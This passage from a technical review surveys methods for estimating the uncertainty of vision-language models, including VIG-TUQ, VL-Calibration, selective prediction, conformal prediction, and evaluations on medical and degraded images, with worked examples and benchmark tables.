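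In an invented example, a model writes "The banana is green", and the entropies of the four words are 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90. The mean is 0.30. If "green" has a combined weight of 0.7 and the other words 0.1 each, the weighted score is 0.66. If "The" had the entropy of 0.90 and "green" had 0.10, the mean would still be 0.30, but the weighted score would be 0.18. Weighting the words this way addresses the main weakness of token entropy on long answers.

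VIG-TUQ can't detect an answer that ignores the image altogether, because its weights would be the same if the image had a tenth of its usual effect on every token. When an answer has only one token, the weights are constant, so VIG-TUQ ranks answers just as token entropy does.

Hoche and colleagues tested seven models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on OKVQA (general knowledge), VizWiz, VQA-RAD (radiology) and AdVQA (questions chosen to be difficult). VIG-TUQ was the best or joint best token-level method on all four, ahead of two that use an external language model to decide which tokens or alternatives matter. Its largest gain over token entropy was 0.042, on VQA-RAD. These are the averages over the four datasets, with running times measured on OKVQA:

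| Method | AUROC | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.633 | 1.01 |
| Weighted by the effect of removing the image | 0.634 | 1.32 |
| Weighted by attention to the image | 0.656 | 1.21 |
| VIG-TUQ (both weights) | 0.662 | 1.37 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.649 | 4.69 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.669 | 5.68 |

In VIG-TUQ, comparing the probabilities with and without the image adds almost nothing on its own, and most of the gain comes from attention. The method is still useful, because it does slightly better than semantic entropy in less than a third of the time. Its settings were tuned for every pair of model and dataset, but most of the gain remains with one setting per model, which gives an average AUROC of about 0.655.

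### Separate confidence in seeing and reasoning

VL-Calibration changes the vision-language model instead of adding a score to it. The model learns to describe the image, state its confidence in the description, reason about the question, state its confidence in the reasoning, and then answer. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$c=\frac{2\,c_{\mathrm{vis}}\,c_{\mathrm{reas}}}{c_{\mathrm{vis}}+c_{\mathrm{reas}}}$$

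If the model is 0.9 confident in what it sees and 0.3 confident in its reasoning, the harmonic mean of the two is 0.45, while an ordinary average would be 0.60. The harmonic mean is useful here because it stays closer to the lower number, and a weak step makes the whole answer doubtful.

Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers and for an overall confidence close to 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Visual confidence needs its own target, but no dataset marks whether each description is accurate. Xiao and colleagues therefore calculate one:

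$$S_{\mathrm{vis}}=\log(D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\epsilon)-\log(H+\epsilon)$$

*D<sub>KL</sub>* measures how much masking 80% of the image changes the model's probabilities for the description, *H* is the description's mean token entropy, and *ε* is a small constant. The target is high when the description depends on the image and the model is confident in the wording. Training rescales the target to between 0 and 1 and reduces the model's reward in proportion to the squared difference between the target and the model's stated visual confidence. When an answer is wrong, training also penalizes the least visually certain tokens of the description slightly more.

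The team trained the models on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested them on thirteen benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and other reasoning. They compared the method with ten others, seven of which also involve training. These are the averages:

| Model | Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Untrained, stated percentage | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| | Strongest baseline | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
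| | VL-Calibration | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Untrained, stated percentage | 0.610 | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| | Strongest baseline | 0.731 | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| | VL-Calibration | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.071 |

The strongest baseline for the 4B model is RLCR, a text method that trains a model to state a single confidence. Both RLCR and VL-Calibration make stated confidence far more useful than it is in the untrained model, so much of the improvement comes from training in general. Each version of the model makes different mistakes, so their AUROCs are calculated on different sets of answers. VL-Calibration also beats RLCR on InternVL3.5-4B, with an AUROC of 0.701 compared with 0.649.

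The team added the parts of the method to RLCR one at a time on Qwen3-VL-4B:

| Version | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, no visual target | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy only | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from masking only | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Visual target from both | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Full method, with the extra token penalty | 0.763 | 0.098 |

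Asking a model for two confidences doesn't help unless the visual confidence has its own target. Entropy is as useful a target as masking, even though it doesn't measure dependence on the image. Adding masking to entropy raises AUROC by another 0.028.

Training makes the model's stated confidence more sensitive to a missing image. When Xiao and colleagues removed the images from a set of mathematics problems, the trained model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22, while RLCR's fell only from 0.94 to 0.53. This doesn't establish that confidence also falls when the model fails to use an image that is present, which is much harder to detect than a missing image.

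### Does dependence on the image predict correctness?

The premise has the clearest support when the language prior is wrong. VILP pairs the same question with ordinary images and with images that contradict common knowledge. Park and colleagues found that all four text methods they tried on LLaVA-1.5-7B did much worse on the contradictory images, with entropy's performance falling by 40.9%. The premise also has some support on ordinary questions. On OKVQA, Hoche and colleagues found that removing the image changed the model's hidden states more for correct and confident answers than for incorrect and uncertain ones.

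The image-swap test on VLCB gave the opposite result. On Qwen3-VL-8B, answers whose first token stayed the same after the swap were correct 73.5% of the time, compared with 65.9% for answers that changed. On Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 71.1% and 59.0%. Treating a changed answer as a sign of correctness would give an AUROC of about 0.46 on Qwen and 0.45 on Gemma, slightly worse than chance. Some of this may be due to "no" answers about absent objects, which can be correct and grounded in the image but still stay the same after the swap.

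But even a perfect measure of grounding would not always show whether an answer is correct. Ungrounded answers are often right, and a model that relies entirely on the image can still be wrong, for example by misreading a price on a blurred label. If ungrounded answers are right 90% of the time and grounded ones 60%, lowering confidence in the ungrounded ones makes the ranking of answers by confidence worse. Checking for grounding helps only where ungrounded answers are more likely to be wrong, or where it adds information to another signal of error.

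This may be why the methods that work best don't rely on grounding alone. BICR also learns from correctness labels, and VAUQ and VL-Calibration also use entropy. SVAR, which uses only visual attention, averaged 0.48 in Park and colleagues' tests, with scores ranging from 0.29 to 0.62. However, SVAR was designed to detect invented objects in descriptions, not to judge whole answers.

That retest is one of the few results here that don't come from a method's own designers. Another is Seifi and colleagues' test of VASE, which did slightly better than semantic entropy but may have used more samples. The main gains reported for BICR, VAUQ, VIG-TUQ and VL-Calibration all come from the teams that designed them, and none of the four papers lists any of the other three methods as a baseline. VILP's paired images would suit a test comparing these methods, because each method could be scored separately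 on cases where the language prior is right and cases where it is wrong.

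## Are the scores reliable enough to decide when a model should answer?

The scores help a system choose which questions to answer, but not well enough for uses where mistakes have serious consequences. On short answers, the best method Seifi and colleagues tested lets a system answer about half of the questions while keeping wrong answers to at most a fifth of those it gives. Scores that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would let it answer about three-quarters. The scores also tend to be least reliable where they are most needed, such as on medical images the model reads poorly or photographs that are too dark.

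### Coverage at a risk budget

In selective prediction, a system answers only the questions on which its confidence is above a threshold, and leaves the others to a person or a stronger model. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate on those answers. Lowering the threshold increases coverage but usually increases risk too. With *τ* as the threshold, coverage at a risk budget *r* is

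$$\mathrm{Cov@}r=\max_{\tau}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{Risk}(\tau)\le r$$

Even a perfect ranking can't give full coverage if the model makes too many mistakes. With such a ranking, the system would accept every correct answer first, then add wrong ones until they made up a share *r* of the total. If the model's accuracy is *a*, the ceiling is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\max}=\frac{a}{1-r}$$

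Suppose a model answers 62% of 1,000 questions correctly, and no more than 20% of the answers the system accepts may be wrong. The system can accept at most 775 answers, 620 correct and 155 wrong, for a coverage of about 0.78. If the model's accuracy is 80% or more, the system can answer every question.

These are the ceilings for Seifi and colleagues' twelve models at a 20% limit, with the highest coverage that any single method reached:

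| Answers | Accuracy | Ceiling | Best coverage | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.51 | Kernel Language Entropy |
| One sentence | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 | P(True) |
| Long | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.36 | P(True) |

The average for short answers combines datasets with very different results. On ScienceQA, the models average 85% accuracy, so most of them can answer every question and stay within the limit without any confidence score. On MMMU, they average 46% accuracy, which limits coverage to at most 0.57, but no method gets above 0.20.

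These figures are also optimistic because the evaluator picks the best threshold after seeing which answers are right. A deployed system has to set its threshold in advance, so it may exceed its limit on new questions. A 20% limit is loose for tasks such as reading medical scans. At 5%, the ceiling for short answers would still be 0.65, but actual coverage could fall much further.

### Confident errors reduce coverage most

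Two estimators can have the same AUROC and very different coverage. In this invented example, each ranks ten answers to the same questions from most to least confident, with ✓ for a correct answer and ✗ for a wrong one:

| Estimator | Ranking | AUROC | Coverage at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✓ ✓ | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| B | ✓ ✗ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗ | 0.625 | 0.1 |

With A, the system can accept the first five answers, because only one of them is wrong. With B, it can accept only the first. The wrong answer in second place raises the error rate to 50%, and it never falls back to 20%. AUROC counts all pairs of right and wrong answers equally, while coverage depends mainly on how many wrong answers are near the top.

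The method with the best AUROC isn't always the best choice for selective prediction. On long answers, Kernel Language Entropy has a slightly higher AUROC than P(True) but lower coverage (0.33 compared with 0.36). Letting the model answer "unknown" gives a coverage of 0 on long answers, because all the answers it doesn't flag have the same score and more than 20% of them are wrong.

Coverage varies more between models (from 0.20 to 0.61, averaged over three leading methods) than between methods (from 0.17 to 0.46, averaged over the models). This is partly because more accurate models have a higher coverage ceiling, but better models can also get closer to their ceiling. Qwen2-VL-2B has a ceiling of about 0.60 and reaches 0.25 with the best of the three methods, while Qwen2-VL-72B has a ceiling of about 0.85 and reaches 0.65.

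### What recalibration can't fix

To turn raw scores into error probabilities, Seifi and colleagues sort a sample of labelled answers into eight groups by score and give each group its observed error rate. They then adjust the rates so that greater uncertainty never corresponds to a lower error rate. The table compares the results on all the test sets with those from predicting the sample's overall error rate for every answer.

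| Method | ECE after recalibration | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.109 | 0.192 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.118 | 0.204 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.109 | 0.211 |
| P(True) | 0.131 | 0.213 |
| Stated percentage | 0.114 | 0.215 |
| Constant | 0.110 | 0.233 |

Recalibration cuts P(True)'s ECE from 0.25 to 0.13, but no method's ECE is noticeably better than the constant's. Seifi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to differences between benchmarks. A mapping fitted to a mixture of benchmarks gives confidence that is too low for an easy one like ScienceQA and too high for a hard one like MMMU. The Brier score, which also reflects discrimination, is 18% lower for Kernel Language Entropy than for the constant.

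Recalibration can't improve the order of the answers, so it can't increase coverage. The team concludes that safe deployment depends on better ranking. Good calibration would still help a system choose its threshold, because the system could estimate its risk from the average confidence of the answers it accepts. But an average calibration error of 11 points is too large for this when the risk limit is 20%.

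### Choosing the estimator by answer length

No single method is best at every answer length, so Seifi and colleagues propose choosing one based on the length of the model's answer. They use maximum token entropy at temperature 1 for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones. As an optional step, they ask the question again and allow the model to reply "unknown". If it does, they move its original answer to the bottom of the confidence ranking.

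| Method | Passes | AUROC, all sets | Coverage, short | Coverage, one sentence | Coverage, long | Coverage, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel Language Entropy | 11 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Recipe without abstention | 2 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Recipe with abstention | 3 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The full recipe has a higher average AUROC than any single method and takes about a quarter as many passes as Kernel Language Entropy, but its coverage is only 0.02 higher. The abstention step raises AUROC by 0.05 but leaves average coverage unchanged. This suggests that most of the answers it flags already had low confidence. Ranking them last improves AUROC, but the system would have withheld them anyway. To increase coverage, the step would have to catch more high-confidence errors.

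The recipe also needs testing on new data, because the team designed it after seeing how each method did on these benchmarks. The choice of methods doesn't seem critical, since using semantic entropy or Kernel Language Entropy for the longest answers gives almost the same AUROC. The recipe can run only on models that provide token probabilities.

### Conformal prediction

A system can return a set of possible answers instead of accepting or declining a single one. Conformal prediction builds this set to contain the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, as long as new questions resemble the ones used for calibration.

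For multiple-choice questions, a simple version gives each option *y* a score of one minus the model's probability for it, so unlikely options have high scores:

$$s(x,y)=1-p(y\mid x)$$

The researcher collects *n* calibration questions with known answers, computes the score of each correct option, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For a target of 90%, the cut-off is the score at position 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up. For a new question, the set contains every option with a score no higher than the cut-off.

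With 99 calibration questions, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, an option needs a probability of at least 0.15 to be included in the set. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains the first two. If the probabilities are 0.30, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.18, it contains all four.

The method works because, if the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its correct option is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of having a rank from 1 to 90. This is true even if the model's probabilities are poor, although poor probabilities make the sets larger.

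Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, tested conformal prediction on 18 vision-language models and six multiple-choice datasets. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, with a target of 90%. These are the results for InternVL3-8B with the simple score:

| Dataset | Options (maximum) | Accuracy | Average set size | Sets with the correct answer |
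|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 5 | 90.4% | 1.0 | 92.2% |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 6 | 81.8% | 1.3 | 90.4% |
| MMMU | 5 | 58.1% | 2.5 | 92.2% |
| WorldMedQA-V (medical exams) | 6 | 49.9% | 3.5 | 91.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 6 | 30.0% | 4.0 | 89.5% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 30.6% | 6.8 | 89.3% |

The sets contain the correct answer at close to the target rate on every dataset, but on the hardest datasets they are too large to be much use. On MMMU-Pro, LLaVA-1.5-7B's sets contain the correct answer 91.4% of the time but average 9.2 options. Nine options chosen at random from ten would contain it 90% of the time, so the model's probabilities add essentially nothing.

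Azad and colleagues find that larger models have smaller sets, and conclude that more accurate models also estimate their uncertainty better. However, a more accurate model will usually have smaller sets anyway, because it gives the correct option a higher probability. Separating the two effects requires comparing models with similar accuracy. Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o mini and InternVL3-2B have average accuracies between 49.9% and 51.1%, and their average set sizes are also similar, at 4.0, 3.7 and 3.6.

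For models that don't provide token probabilities, the team asks the model to write a likelihood for each option. On GPT-4o mini, which provides both, the written likelihoods and token probabilities had an average correlation of only 0.29 over five datasets. The formal guarantee still holds with such substitutes because the ranking argument works with any score, though weak scores make the sets larger. The team is therefore too pessimistic in suggesting that these substitutes lack formal guarantees.

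### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The 90% is an average over all questions. If 80% of the photographs a system receives are clear and 20% are blurred, its sets could contain the correct answer 96% of the time for clear photographs and only 66% of the time for blurred ones. The overall rate would still be 90%, but the sets for blurred photographs would miss the correct answer much more often than the guarantee suggests.

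The guarantee also fails if new questions differ from the calibration questions. Azad and colleagues tested this by calibrating a more cautious score on one dataset and testing it on another. Its hit rate was 93.5% when the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset. Across datasets, the average fell only slightly, to 92.8%, but 6 of the 30 transfers missed the 90% target. The lowest rate was 83%, when they calibrated on MMMU-Pro and tested on MMMU or WorldMedQA-V. Nobody can tell whether the hit rate has fallen below the target without labelling some of the new questions.

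Conformal prediction in this form also needs a fixed list of options, so it doesn't work directly on free-form answers. If the list doesn't include the correct answer, the prediction set can't either.

### Uncertainty on medical images

Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, tested how well uncertainty scores work on medical images. They used 1,680 multiple-choice questions, 210 for each of eight types of image, including MRI, X-ray and microscopy. They applied eight methods to twelve models, two of them biomedical. Three of the methods use token probabilities, four measure how much ten sampled answers differ, and one combines both.

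The models answered only 34% to 47% of the questions correctly. Ranking answers by the probability of the chosen option's token worked best, or statistically tied for best, on 11 of the 12 models. This method's AUROC averaged 0.62, ranging from 0.49 on Molmo-7B to 0.72 on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The two biomedical models had the worst calibration overall, so medical training didn't make their scores reliable.

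The team broke down the results by image type for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model. The scores were most reliable on MRI, where the model got 69% of the questions right. They were least reliable on endoscopy and histopathology (images of tissue under a microscope), where it got about a third right. On these two types, every method had an AUROC of about 0.60 or less and an ECE of about 0.40. The scores thus worked worst where the model made the most mistakes, which is one of the team's two main reasons for saying that uncertainty isn't a safety net.

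Some of this decline would happen even with an ideal estimator. Suppose a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. At 32% accuracy, it would know about 9% and guess another 23% correctly. No score can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so an estimator that identified which answers the model knew would have an AUROC of about 0.65. At 69% accuracy, the same estimator would reach about 0.93. Guessing doesn't explain the poor calibration, though, because a model that is guessing should have low confidence.

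The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was strong for many combinations of model and method, but close to zero for some and reversed for others, including Molmo-7B with the option-token score. These correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only eight types of image.

### When the correct option is missing

The team's other reason comes from a test in which they changed the answer options. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points when they added "None of the options is correct" and kept the correct answer, and by 12 to 33 points when they replaced the correct answer with this option. Average uncertainty rarely rose in response, and ECE increased by 2.5 to 38.7 points for every combination of model and method.

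Some models almost never chose the new "none" option when it was correct. Molmo-7B's accuracy fell from 34% to under 2%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 42% to under 10%. These models may be biased against choosing "none" in general, so the drop doesn't prove that they failed to detect the missing answer. But their answers were wrong far more often, so a useful uncertainty score should have risen whatever the cause.

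Fazla and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty on questions it had originally answered correctly gave some warning of which answers would become wrong after the change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the option-token score had an AUROC of 0.80 when they added the new option and 0.65 when it replaced the correct answer. The figures for GPT-4.1-Mini were 0.77 and 0.63.

Some of these changed answers may reflect ordinary instability. When the team added the option, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's answers changed from right to wrong on 12% of all questions, about a quarter of those it had answered correctly. Its accuracy fell by only 7 points, so its answers to about 5% of all questions must have changed from wrong to right. The team doesn't consider the signal strong or consistent enough to predict individual failures.

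All the questions come from one English multiple-choice collection, and the team didn't have clinicians check that each could be answered. The study also didn't test hidden-state probes or conformal prediction. A probe trained on labelled medical images might do better, although VLCB's probes, trained on everyday photographs, did poorly on medical images.

### Confidence on degraded images

*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested whether a model's stated confidence falls as an image gets worse. The researchers added noise, blur or compression at five strengths and prompted GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus for an answer and a confidence percentage. Confidence fell more slowly than accuracy, so the models became more overconfident, especially on hard questions. In one example, GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95%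 confidence. After the researchers added a little noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

On 13 difficult counting questions, the models gave a range that they were supposed to be 95% sure contained the true number. The range usually contained it less than 25% of the time, even when the model's best guess was close.

On the hard questions, GPT-4V refused to answer more often than the other two models and had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). Refusing seemed to help, though this may be partly because the researchers left refusals out of the calculation, leaving GPT-4V with an easier set of questions. The researchers collected more than 3,700 answers, but to only 78 different questions, and all three models are now several generations old.

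These models didn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers couldn't compare stated confidence with an internal score. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) made that comparison with two small open models. The models had to identify which of four dishes a photograph showed. Ferdous used 100 photographs, both clean and with six kinds of damage at three strengths each. The internal score was the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

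Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. SmolVLM almost never gave a percentage at all. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2-VL-2B, with error counts estimated from its accuracy:

| Image | Errors per 100 answers | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
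| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The internal score was clearly better in most conditions, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Ferdous describes the difference as statistically robust in four conditions, including clean images, but the model made only about one error in each, so a single different mistake could change the AUROC completely. The conditions with 7 to 13 errors are more convincing, though still imprecise. SmolVLM's internal score was above chance in every condition, but often by too little to be conclusive.

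Neither score was reliable in severe low light. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance for four options, but its average internal confidence fell by only about 6 percentage points. SmolVLM's accuracy fell to 42%, and its internal AUROC was 0.54. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model answers, instead of relying on a confidence threshold to catch such photographs.

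Recalibrating Qwen2-VL-2B on clean images made its overconfidence in severe low light worse. On clean images, the model stated a confidence of about 90% but was right 99% of the time, so the correction raised that confidence to about 99%, and the ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, where the model was already far too confident, the same correction raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

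Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that deliberately tampering with an image can corrupt a model's confidence scores without changing its answer.
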